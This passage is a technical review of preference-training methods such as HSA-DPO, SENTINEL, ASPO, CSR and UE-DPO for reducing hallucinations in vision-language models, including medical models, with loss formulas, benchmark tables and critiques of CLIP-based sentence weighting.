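Human correction is slow and expensive. Some later methods compute sentence weights without any labels, while HSA-DPO (2024) uses AI models to label errors. GPT-4V checked a small set of answers sentence by sentence for errors in objects, attributes and relationships, and a smaller detector learned from those labels. The detector then flagged errors in new answers, and a rewriting step corrected them to produce the preferred versions. Peng and colleagues report 6,000 pairs, but the released dataset has 8,386.

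HSA-DPO also grades how serious the errors are. In its released code, a severity weight w multiplies the rejected answer's term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HSA}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}-w\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,m)}\right)$$

The detector identifies which sentence is wrong, but w applies to the whole rejected answer. This weight also disturbs the cancellation that makes corrected pairs useful, because a word in the opening that both answers share now has a net coefficient of 1 − w instead of zero. If w is 1.5, the loss pushes such a word down half as hard as an ordinary rejected word, even though the word is correct. If w is below 1, the loss pushes the word up.

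In Peng and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA-1.5 13B, plain DPO on HSA-DPO's pairs lowered the Object HalBench response rate from 46.0% to 6.7%, and the severity weights lowered it further to 5.3%. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, retrained the 7B version on the released pairs for one epoch and found no such benefit:

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | POPE F1 |
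|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.00% | 35.9% | 51.7% | 84.18 |
| Plain DPO | 37.67% | 25.2% | 49.9% | 83.88 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.00% | 25.1% | 50.0% | 83.91 |

If the test used the usual 300 descriptions, plain DPO and HSA-DPO differ by one description on Object HalBench. The two experiments used different model sizes and training settings, so their absolute rates aren't comparable. In both, though, nearly all of the improvement came from the preference pairs.

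Alqahtani and colleagues also tried requiring a larger margin for more severe errors. They subtracted λS from the log-ratio difference before multiplying it by β, where S is the severity scaled from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, this shifts the margin by at most 0.05, which raises a pair's initial gradient weight from 0.50 to only about 0.51. This version had the lowest Object HalBench rate, 36.0%, but they had also filtered and repaired its training pairs. The severity term was probably too weak to explain the difference.

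Another weakness is that their score averages severity over the errors in an answer. An answer with one major error scores 3, but adding two minor errors lowers its score to 1.67.

The filtering step shows how uncertain the pair labels are. Alqahtani and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini whether each preferred answer was clearly better grounded in the image. Both judges rejected 568 of the 8,386 pairs. That number rose to 1,254 after the researchers added two worked examples to the instructions.

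*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies sentence-by-sentence correction to models that reason before they answer. The open model Qwen3-VL receives the image, the question and the correct answer, then finds and corrects unsupported statements in the reasoning chain. The corrected chain becomes the preferred one and the original becomes a rejected one. But the loss compares complete chains, so it has no separate term for the corrected sentences.

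### Comparing only the next sentence

SENTINEL goes further than these methods because its loss covers one sentence at a time. In descriptions of 300 MSCOCO images, Peng and colleagues found that invented objects became more common as the text went on, and that removing them from the second sentence made them less likely in later sentences. They concluded that training should target the point where a hallucination first appears.

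SENTINEL builds a description sentence by sentence and forms preference pairs from candidates for each next sentence. A parser extracts the objects in each candidate, and the detectors Grounding DINO and YOLO-World search the image for them. An object counts as factual if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. SENTINEL ignores objects on which they disagree. The preferred sentence must contain only factual objects and mention something from the earlier text. SENTINEL then adds this sentence to the description and repeats the process.

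The loss, C-DPO, is the ordinary DPO loss on the two candidate sentences, with the earlier sentences added to the input. The earlier sentences affect the candidates' probabilities, but the loss does not directly train the model to produce those earlier sentences. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, Peng and colleagues built 8,600 preference pairs from about 4,000 images without human labels or a large commercial model.

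The next table comes from their comparison of methods on that model. HA-DPO trains on whole answers that GPT-4 has corrected and restyled. TPO swaps individual topics in an answer for better or worse versions. MM-Vet tests a mix of skills, including recognition, reading and spatial awareness.

| Method | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | HallusionBench accuracy | MM-Vet score |
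|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 52.7% | 35.5% | 46.86% | 31.0 |
| HA-DPO | 37.0% | 30.9% | 47.74% | 30.6 |
| POVID | 33.4% | 28.7% | 46.59% | 31.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.8% | 15.7% | 35.43% | 29.9 |
| TPO | 5.6% | 20.5% | 40.12% | 25.7 |
| SENTINEL | 4.3% | 14.6% | 47.56% | 32.6 |

SENTINEL cut the number of descriptions containing an invented object by more than 90%. RLAIF-V and TPO lowered the model's score on HallusionBench, while SENTINEL raised it, but only by 0.7 points, or about eight of the 1,129 questions. The model's answers therefore probably follow changes in the image little better than before.

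Newer models follow the same pattern. Qwen2.5-VL 7B started with fewer errors, and its error rate on Object HalBench fell from 15.0% to 4.7%, while its HallusionBench accuracy barely changed, from 52.00% to 52.08%.

### Where SENTINEL's gains come from

Peng and colleagues also built a response-level version. They used the same sampling and detectors to assemble complete descriptions with as few or as many hallucinations as possible, then ran standard DPO on 8,600 pairs. The Object HalBench hallucination rate was 10.1%, compared with 4.3% for C-DPO. Sentence-level training therefore cut the remaining errors by more than half, but response-level training alone achieved almost nine-tenths of the total reduction from 52.7%.

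The rate also depended on the text that the pairs continued. It was 4.3% when that text consisted of clean sentences, 8.6% when it was the model's ordinary output, and 14.3% when it consisted of sentences with hallucinations.

Style made less difference. When Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword both sentences in every pair without changing their content, the rate rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%, though the MM-Vet score fell from 32.6 to 31.3, losing most of its gain. The model assigned the reworded sentences lower probability, and training separated the preferred from the rejected ones less well. RLAIF-V's tests with human-corrected answers showed a much larger loss from off-policy text, but the corrections also changed the content.

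Label errors had a larger effect than rewording. Training on labels from Grounding DINO alone gave a rate of 14.3%, compared with 12.3% for YOLO-World alone and 6.6% for the two together. In another test, counting disputed objects as factual instead of ignoring them raised the rate from 4.3% to 10.3%. These errors are about whether an object is present, the easiest kind for a detector to check.

### What the detectors never check

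The parser turns each sentence into short statements. From "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table", it extracts that the cat is little, that the cat is black, that the cat sits on the chair and that the chair is next to the table. A program could check the cat's colour and both relations in this form, but SENTINEL discards them. It keeps only the subject from statements with "is" or "are", and only the two things connected from the others. Another filter removes nouns for attributes, states, shapes, quantities and locations. The detectors receive "cat", "chair" and "table", the same list they would receive for a white cat under the chair.

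The training signal can even favour an error, as whole-answer scores can. If one sentence puts a dog on the wrong side of a chair and another has the right side but an invented lamp, the first becomes the preferred sentence and is added to the supposedly hallucination-free text. If these mistaken preferences favour "left" as often as "right", they cancel out over thousands of pairs and the model learns nothing about position. If the model habitually makes the same error, the pairs may reinforce it.

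Peng and colleagues nevertheless found gains on every type of yes/no question in AMBER. The table gives F1 scores. State, number and action are subtypes of attribute.

| Question type | 7B before | 7B, HA-DPO | 7B, SENTINEL | 13B before | 13B, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 82.4 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| Attribute, overall | 64.0 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| State | 57.7 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 66.6 |
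| Number | 69.9 | 78.5 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 81.6 |
| Action | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Relation | 67.7 | 68.7 | 70.6 | 44.9 | 51.5 |

Scores on existence questions, which test what the detectors check, improved most in both models. The gains on other types of question show that training on objects can carry over to them, though the reason is unclear. The model may rely more on the image in general, or it may just be more likely to answer "no". HA-DPO, which compares whole answers, scored higher than SENTINEL on number questions (78.5 against 74.8). GPT-4 can detect a wrong count when it corrects an answer for HA-DPO, but SENTINEL's detectors cannot.

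The two kinds of data also work better together than alone. Adding 6,000 of SENTINEL's pairs to HA-DPO's dataset raised the overall AMBER F1 score from 78.0 to 84.2. SENTINEL alone reached 79.3.

There is even less evidence on left and right, because AMBER's relation questions cover only direct contact. MM-Vet's spatial awareness score rose from 25.9 to 26.8 for the 7B model but fell from 34.5 to 32.7 for the 13B model, so there is no sign of consistent improvement.

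### Does the earlier text strengthen the preference?

C-DPO puts the earlier sentences in the input, but nothing in its loss requires them to influence the preference. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, tested whether they do. If a clean sentence is better than a hallucinated one, they argue, then the margin between the two should grow when the model also has a correct description of the image to read. They call the growth contextual preference gain:

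$$\mathrm{CPG}=M(x,m,c)-M(x,m)$$

The gain is the DPO margin M with the earlier sentences c in the input, minus M without them. The image stays in the input both times. If the margin is 2.0 with the sentences and 1.5 without, the gain is 0.5. Ko and colleagues call c an auxiliary caption, but in SENTINEL's data it consists of the model's own earlier sentences.

They trained Qwen2-VL 2B on SENTINEL's pairs with DPO, SimPO (which uses no reference model) and RDPO (which adjusts for length). On 2,000 training examples, the gain clustered around zero for all three losses. Among the models they compared, those with a higher gain hallucinated less on both Object HalBench and AMBER. They conclude that these losses leave models "context-blind".

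That conclusion is stronger than the measure allows. Both margins are relative to the reference model, and the appendix to the paper gives an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{CPG}=\beta\,(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here Δ is how much the earlier sentences raise the log-probability of the clean sentence relative to the hallucinated one, computed separately for the trained model and the reference model. If Δ is 3 for both models, the gain is zero even though both use the earlier sentences. A gain near zero therefore shows that training has not increased the influence of the earlier sentences, but the model may still use them.

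Ko and colleagues propose C²-DPO, which adds two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,m,c)-\lambda_c\log\sigma(\mathrm{CPG})+\lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,m)$$

The term with λ_c rewards a larger gain. The model could increase the gain by lowering the margin without context, so the term with λ_u also applies DPO without context. Both weights are between 0.3 and 0.5. In the table, hallucination rates are percentages of descriptions.

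| Training on SENTINEL's pairs | LLaVA-1.5 7B: Object HalBench | AMBER | HallusionBench accuracy | Qwen2-VL 2B: Object HalBench | AMBER | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 46.86 | 16.1 | 35.5 | 51.11 |
| DPO without earlier sentences | 27.4 | 25.5 | 47.83 | 6.0 | 39.9 | 51.37 |
| C-DPO | 5.9 | 14.9 | 47.48 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 51.55 |
| C²-DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 | 47.03 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 52.08 |

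Including the earlier sentences in training makes the largest difference. Without them, the model learns to open a description with a sentence that belongs in the middle, which may be why the results are so much worse. C²-DPO adds a smaller gain. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowered the Object HalBench rate by 1.1 points from the 5.9% that Ko and colleagues measured for C-DPO. Peng and colleagues had reported 4.3% for C-DPO, so the two C-DPO results differ by more than the gain claimed for C²-DPO.

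Testing the terms separately also weakens the case that a low gain causes hallucinations. Adding only the term that rewards a larger gain left LLaVA-1.5 at 5.9% and raised Qwen2-VL's rate from 2.5% to 3.5%. The improvement appeared only when both terms were used. C²-DPO had a clearer advantage when the earlier text was unreliable. When that text was masked with probability one half during training, Qwen2-VL's rate was 8.4% under C²-DPO and 13.0% under C-DPO.

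In some of the printed examples, C²-DPO corrects fine-grained errors. It describes a hot dog as covered in chili where the baseline describes mustard, and it counts two hot-air balloons where the baseline counts three. Ko and colleagues don't report how often such corrections occur.

They also tried removing the image instead of the earlier sentences, which comes closer to testing whether the model uses the image. Qwen2-VL's Object HalBench rate was again 1.6%, but its AMBER rate was 18.2%, slightly worse than C-DPO's 17.5%. Adding noise to the image gave nearly the same rates, 1.7% and 18.1%.

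## Can sentences be weighted without labels?

A program can weight sentences without labels, using how well each one matches the image and how confidently the model predicts it. In the main test of this idea, this weighting beat plain DPO by 1.3 to 2.0 points on average across nine general benchmarks. But neither signal measures whether a sentence is true. Image-text similarity barely changes when a sentence swaps left and right or changes a count, and a model can be very confident about a mistake it makes often.

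### How ASPO computes its weights

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ASPO*, split the preferred answer into sentences and compute two numbers for each. The first is S, the CLIP similarity between the sentence and the image, which CLIP-DPO uses to rank whole captions. The second is perplexity, which measures how unsure the model is about a sentence s of N tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in s}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,m,y_{<j})\Big)$$

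A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. ASPO rescales both numbers within the answer, so that the best sentence gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and averages them:

$$S'_i=\frac{S_i-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}},\qquad \omega_i=\alpha S'_i+(1-\alpha)P'_i,\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

P′ is the rescaled perplexity, with its sign reversed so that the most confident sentence gets 1. The weight ω then enters the DPO margin:

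$$M^*=\frac{R}{R^*}\sum_i\beta(1+\omega_i)\,a_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,m)}$$

Here a_i is the log-ratio between the trained and reference models for sentence i, R is the preferred answer's ordinary implicit reward, and R* is the weighted sum. The fraction keeps answers from gaining reward just because they have more sentences. The rejected answer has no sentence weights.

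The sum equals R*, so the first term simplifies to R, and M* is exactly the ordinary DPO margin. The weights can therefore affect training only if the code treats the fraction as a constant when it computes the gradient. The fraction is undefined at the start, when both rewards are zero, and it can turn negative. For example, with log-ratios of 1.0 and −0.6 and weights of 0 and 1, it is 0.4/(−0.2) = −2, and training would lower the probability of the preferred answer's first sentence. A working implementation presumably guards against this.

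### A three-sentence example

Suppose a preferred answer has three correct sentences. The scores below are invented, and the last column assumes that the three log-ratios are equal.

| Sentence | Similarity, rescaled | Perplexity, rescaled | Weight ω | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A brown dog sits on a rug." | 0.31 → 1.00 | 3 → 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| "The dog is to the left of a chair." | 0.27 → 0.33 | 2 → 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
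| "A lamp stands behind them." | 0.25 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

The lamp sentence is true, but it gets little more than half the weight of the first sentence because some sentence has to rank last. If all three sentences were wrong, with every similarity 0.10 lower and every perplexity twice as high, the rescaled scores and the weights would stay the same, and the first sentence would still get a multiplier of 1.19.

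Rescaling also exaggerates small differences. In a two-sentence answer, one sentence gets a similarity score of 1 and the other 0, even if their CLIP scores were 0.301 and 0.300. If perplexity ranks them in the opposite order, both weights are 0.5 and cancel in the fraction, so ASPO reduces to plain DPO, as it also does for one-sentence answers.

A single wrong word may barely change the weights. If changing "left" to "right" lowered the similarity from 0.27 to 0.268, the second sentence's weight would drop from 0.67 to 0.65. Because the multiplier is normally positive, training would still make the wrong sentence more likely.

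### What ASPO gained

The training pairs need no labels either. The model answers about 20,000 questions twice, once with the original image and once with a version full of noise. The answer based on the original image becomes the preferred one, and about 16,000 pairs remain after Wang and colleagues remove those with identical answers. No step checks whether the preferred answer is correct.

The nine benchmarks in the table include MM-Vet, POPE and LLaVA-Bench. SHR measures how often sentences contain hallucinations, so lower is better.

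| Base model | Nine-test average: before | DPO | ASPO | SHR: before | DPO | ASPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 13B | 43.86 | 44.50 | 45.84 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 62.59 | 63.12 | 65.16 | 36.7 | 40.1 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 65.93 | 67.03 | 68.80 | 37.2 | 47.4 | 34.8 |

Plain DPO on these pairs increased hallucination in all three models, and ASPO reversed the increase. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, however, more than half of the average gain over DPO came from LLaVA-Bench, where the score rose from 65.7 to 75.7. The other eight scores rose by about one point on average. None of these results measures colours, counts or sides separately. In one printed example, the trained model corrects a relational error by answering that some trees are not taller than the giraffes beside them.

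The ablations suggest that CLIP contributes little. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, weights from perplexity alone gave the same average as the full method, 65.16, and weights from CLIP similarity alone gave 64.91. SHR was 35.2 with perplexity alone, 34.6 with similarity alone, and 33.9 with both. Two different signals produced nearly the same gain, so it may not matter much which sentences get the extra weight. Training with randomly shuffled weights would test this.

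Weighting single tokens instead of sentences lowered the average to 59.56, below the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model is most confident about conjunctions and prepositions, so the words with the key information get too little weight. Adaptive weights for whole responses gave an even lower average, 54.90.

### CSR, an earlier use of the same signals

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, had already combined likelihood and CLIP similarity, but to choose answers instead of weighting the loss. Their method, CSR, generates several candidates for each sentence and scores each candidate s:

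$$R(s)=\lambda\,\max\big(100\cos(\text{image},s),0\big)+(1-\lambda)\prod_{j\in s}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,m,y_{<j})$$

CSR continues from both the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. When the answers are complete, it adds up each answer's sentence scores and runs ordinary DPO, with the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The loss therefore compares whole responses rather than weighting individual sentences. The updated model then generates new pairs, and the process runs for three rounds in total.

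The similarity term is much larger than the likelihood term. A cosine of 0.25 counts as 25, while a 15-token sentence with a probability of 0.8 per token has a likelihood of about 0.035. Unless λ is tiny or the code rescales the terms, similarity should determine almost all of the score. Adding up the scores also rewards extra sentences, since five sentences scoring 20 each beat four scoring 24 each.

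CSR cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions with an invented object from 48.8% to 21.0%. A self-rewarding baseline without CLIP cut it to 24.0%, so most of the reduction didn't require an image score. CLIP seems to have helped more with the 13B model, whose rate fell from 48.3% to 28.0% with CSR and to 37.0% with the baseline. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation on the 7B model, combining likelihood and similarity gave an average score of 72.39 across all the benchmarks, compared with 68.46 for likelihood alone and 67.49 for similarity alone.

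Wang and colleagues report that ASPO averages 66.18 on five shared benchmarks, compared with 65.40 for CSR. Without LLaVA-Bench, CSR is slightly ahead, at 64.0 against 63.8.

### Can CLIP detect a swapped colour or side?

CLIP often detects a changed colour, but rarely detects which object has which colour and almost never detects a changed position. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested this with 1,776 pairs of synthetic images that differ by one edit, each image with a matching caption. An encoder passes a pair only if both correct image-caption combinations score higher than both incorrect ones, which would happen 16.7% of the time with random scores. The table gives pass rates, including for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type.

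| Edit | CLIP B/32 | SigLIP 2 So400m | Best of 14 encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object changes colour | 20.4% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| Two objects swap colours | 2.2% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| The count changes | 1.7% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| An object's position changes | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Two objects swap positions | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Two agents swap roles | 0.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

An encoder that always picks the same caption fails every pair, so scores can fall far below chance. On What's Up, a set of photographs of two objects, CLIP B/32 chose the right caption for 90.7% of the "left of" images but only 11.2% of the "right of" images. As a scorer, it would tend to score "left of" higher regardless of the image.

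To weight sentences, an encoder only has to rank captions for a given image, which is easier than passing the full test. But even on the half of the test that measures this, where chance is 25%, the best of 22 encoders scored 24.5%. Encoders score much higher on SugarCrepe, which pairs each image with a true caption and an altered one. SigLIP 2 chose the true caption 84.3% of the time, but a model can often solve tests of this kind without looking at the image, as *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) points out.

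Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, attribute the weakness to training. CLIP learns to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of unrelated captions, which it can usually do by recognising the words in any order. The encoder also pools the whole image into one list of numbers, mixing properties from different regions. In an example they cite, CLIP matched a picture of a lemon and an eggplant to "a purple lemon". They trained the encoder to match short phrases such as "a red couch" to the relevant parts of the image, which improved results on SugarCrepe. DreamLIP, the only encoder in the table that scored above chance on swapped colours, also learned from short pieces of detailed captions.

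Position is harder to fix. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested whether ten encoders, including three versions of SigLIP 2, matched a caption containing "left" or "right" to the correct photograph rather than its mirror image. After correcting for a general preference for unflipped photographs, they found accuracy of 47% to 51%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the side from the encoders' pooled image features with 77% to 99% accuracy. Captions didn't line up with this information, and for nine of the ten encoders, a search through a million captions found none that reliably did. On more tightly controlled composite images, the pooled features lost the side too, although the encoder's features for separate patches still contained it.

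*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that CLIP's text encoder loses information too, keeping 98% of the signal for colour but only 52% for spatial relations.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou work out which side an object is on from the image patches, without further training. They multiply each patch's horizontal position by its match to the object's name and average the results, which gives a rough location for the object. For "dog to the left of chair", the score is the chair's location minus the dog's. With the dog at −0.5 and the chair at +0.5, the score is +1, and swapping the objects makes it −1. On 118,287 photographs, this raised accuracy on left/right comparisons from 51–53% to 81–96%. A weighting method could use this technique, but it would first have to extract the two objects and their relation from each sentence. An automatic parser extracted these for only 37% of the left/right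 queries.

Vision-language models such as LLaVA receive patch features, while the CLIP score is computed from a single pooled embedding. The model being trained may therefore have better information about left and right than the score used to grade it.

The perplexity signal may also be more sensitive than CLIP. When Delisle and Perona ranked captions by average token likelihood on 200 of their pairs, Qwen2-VL 7B chose the right caption for both images in 36.5% of pairs and LLaVA-1.6 7B in 30.5%, against a chance rate of 25%. But the captions they compared were nearly identical, while ASPO compares different sentences from one answer, and the perplexities of those sentences also depend on how predictable their wording is.

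### When the model assesses itself

Other methods weight tokens by visual sensitivity, meaning how much the model's prediction changes when the image is blurred. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* that this reinforces what the model already sees. If the model can't make out ships in the background, blurring them barely changes its prediction of the word "ships", so that word gets a low weight even though it is the one the model most needs to learn.

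Their method, UE-DPO, looks for such gaps. It takes the token ŷ that the model would predict from the blurred image and compares its logit z with that of the correct token y, both computed on the clear image:

$$u=z(\hat y)-z(y),\qquad \lambda=1+\alpha\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{u-\mu}{\varsigma}\Big)$$

A high u means that the model still favours its guess from the blurred image after seeing the clear one. In preferred answers, UE-DPO applies the multiplier λ to the 40% of tokens with the lowest visual sensitivity, with α at 0.3 for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The constants μ and ς adjust for the typical size and spread of u. Suppose the correct word is "left" but the model guesses "right" from the blurred image, and on the clear image "right" has a logit of 5 and "left" a logit of 3. With μ at 0 and ς at 1, λ is 1.26, so "left" gets 26% more weight. In rejected answers, UE-DPO reduces the penalty on uncertain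 tokens that depend on the image, to avoid erasing useful visual knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on 5,700 pairs from the RLHF-V dataset. Their method reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 34.7% to 17.4%, while plain DPO reduced it to 22.9%. Most of the benefit came from the preferred answers. Weighting only those gave 17.1%, and adjusting only the rejected ones gave 21.7%. On RLAIF-V data, the advantage over DPO was much smaller, 12.5% against 13.4%.

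For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the AMBER rate fell from 44.4% to 14.7%, but accuracy on the benchmark's yes/no questions also fell, from 90.0% to 85.1%. Plain DPO caused most of the loss in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the model becoming more cautious and answering "yes" less often.

ASPO gives more weight to sentences the model finds likely, while UE-DPO gives more weight to words where the model favours something else. Each approach may suit its own data. ASPO's preferred answers are unchecked outputs of the model, so low confidence may indicate an error. UE-DPO's preferred answers come from RLHF-V and include human corrections, so low confidence is more likely to mark something the model has yet to learn. UE-DPO computes its weights automatically, but it still depends on the preferred answer being right.

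Extra weight also can't supply details the model can't perceive. In one RLHF-V example, UE-DPO gave more weight to the words "other people", which correctly described small figures in the distance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's limited perception of tiny objects may restrict what it can learn from such cases.

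## Which errors remain when experts check medical models?

Severe misreadings of medical images become less common after preference training, but many remain, and some minor errors become more common. In a 2026 review of 40 image captions, the share with a severe misreading fell from 82.5% to 50%, while the share with a minor one rose from 7.5% to 30%. Left-right errors were too few to show a clear trend. Another 2026 study got better scores by rewarding only the words that decide whether an answer is medically correct, but it used automatic grading instead of expert review.

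### Nine DPO variants against plain imitation

Most papers on preference training compare a model before and after training, which can't show whether the preferences helped or whether any extra training on medical examples would have done as well. Kim and colleagues therefore added a control, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate reference answers. They drew 10,000 instructions from each model's own training data, used them for both SFT and DPO, and tuned the learning rates separately.

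The researchers trained two medical models of about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, with nine variants of DPO. Some variants contrast a good answer with a bad one, some contrast the original image with a damaged copy, and some do both. The researchers tested the models on 8,231 questions about radiology and pathology images, on writing reports for 1,031 chest X-rays, and on captioning 164 medical images.

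To grade reports and captions, Kim and colleagues split each reference text into single clinical statements and had GPT-4o check whether the model's text agreed with each one. The completeness score gives one point for each statement the model's text supports and half a point for each one it partly supports. The contradiction score counts the statements the model's text contradicts. If a reference has ten statements and a report supports two, partly supports one and contradicts one, its completeness is 25% and its contradiction score is 10%. An invented finding counts against the report only if it contradicts something in the reference.

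All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better for contradiction.

| Training | LLaVA-Med: correct answers | Report completeness | Report contradiction | HuatuoGPT-Vision: correct answers | Report completeness | Report contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 49.1 | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 51.9 | 21.9 | 22.8 |
| Text-Hallu: GPT-4o puts errors into the reference | 41.3 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 53.2 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
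| Text-Hallu plus an imitation term | 42.0 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 51.7 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| Text-Noise: the rejected answer comes from a noisy image | 39.0 | 17.7 | 12.0 | 51.1 | 22.5 | 25.1 |
| Text-Noise plus an imitation term | 40.6 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 24.2 |
| IRPO: best and worst of 20 of the model's answers | 39.0 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 22.1 | 21.6 |
| Image-Noise: noise over the whole image | 40.0 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 23.0 |
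| Image-ROI: noise over the key region | 41.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 52.4 | 22.2 | 22.8 |
| mDPO: cropped image and an answer based on it | 41.9 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| MMedPO: inserted errors and noise over the key region | 40.1 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 51.8 | 22.1 | 22.8 |

Every variant answered more questions correctly than the starting model, but so did SFT. Only three of the nine variants beat SFT on LLaVA-Med, and only four on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Text-Hallu alone beat SFT on both models, by 0.3 and 1.3 points respectively.

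SFT and seven of the nine variants made LLaVA-Med's reports less complete. The two exceptions, Text-Noise and IRPO, improved question answering the least. The completeness of HuatuoGPT-Vision's reports changed by at most one point, and Kim and colleagues note that many of these changes are no larger than the normal variation between runs.

Longer training did not help either. Text-Hallu's accuracy on LLaVA-Med's questions fell from 42% to 35% between the second and fifth passes through the data, while SFT's stayed at 41 to 42%.

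These results are much weaker than those in *MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which reported improvements of 14.2% on questions and 51.7% on reports over the best earlier preference methods, with LLaVA-Med as the base model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, MMedPO did worse than SFT on questions with LLaVA-Med and lowered report completeness by five points. Part of the gap may come from the grading. Zhu and colleagues scored reports with BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which measure how much of the wording matches a reference, so a report with "left" instead of "right" still matches on nearly every word.

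### What the reviewers found

Two reviewers then read 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. One was a doctor of physical medicine and rehabilitation, the other a medical student. Neither was a radiologist, but they could compare the outputs with the reference texts. They called a misreading severe if it could compromise the diagnosis and minor if it left the clinical meaning largely intact.

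They also counted four types of error. In a modality error, the model mistakes one kind of image for another, such as a pathology slide for a clinical photograph. In the other three, it confuses side or position, names the wrong anatomy (calling an arm a leg, for example), or describes the anatomy too vaguely.

| Text and training | No misreading | Minor | Severe | Modality errors | Side or position | Wrong anatomy | Too vague |
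|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, none | 10.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Captions, SFT | 0% | 15.0% | 85.0% | 11 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Captions, Text-Hallu | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 5 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Captions, MMedPO | 15.0% | 17.5% | 67.5% | 9 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Reports, none | 2.5% | 15.0% | 82.5% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Reports, SFT | 5.0% | 17.5% | 77.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Reports, Text-Hallu | 5.0% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
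| Reports, MMedPO | 2.5% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The severity figures in each of the last two rows add up to 97.5%, so each row seems to be missing one report. The paper's introduction also gives the starting rate of severe caption errors as 90%, which matches its results table only if minor errors are included.

Text-Hallu reduced the number of captions with a severe misreading from 33 to 20, and the number of such reports from 33 to 23. SFT barely changed either number, so the improvement probably came from the preference comparison. This is the study's best evidence that DPO has an effect beyond imitation.

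The four specific types of error fell much less. Their total in the captions went from 22 before training to 21 after Text-Hallu. Modality errors fell from 11 to 5, but anatomy errors rose from 6 to 11. Anatomy errors rose about as much under SFT, which suggests that the training examples caused the increase, rather than the preference loss.

Errors of vagueness rose from 9 to 22 with Text-Hallu and to 24 with SFT, while side and position errors fell from 3 to 1. A report that mentions an opacity "in the lung" can't name the wrong side, so vagueness may account for part of that small drop.

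With 40 texts in each group, a reduction of 13 severe captions is unlikely to be due to chance, but a change of one or two side errors could easily be. The four error types also exclude many misreadings. Before training, 39 of the 40 reports contained a misreading, but the reviewers counted only 12 errors of these types. The other misreadings were presumably missed or invented findings.

After a joint practice session, the reviewers' agreement on 30 texts was about 0.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in *TransXplainRRG* (2026), a study of a chest X-ray report generator, where two radiologists who sorted generated reports by risk reached only 0.45. Common errors in those reports included wrong statements about the presence, position or side of medical devices.

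### Training pairs that change one detail

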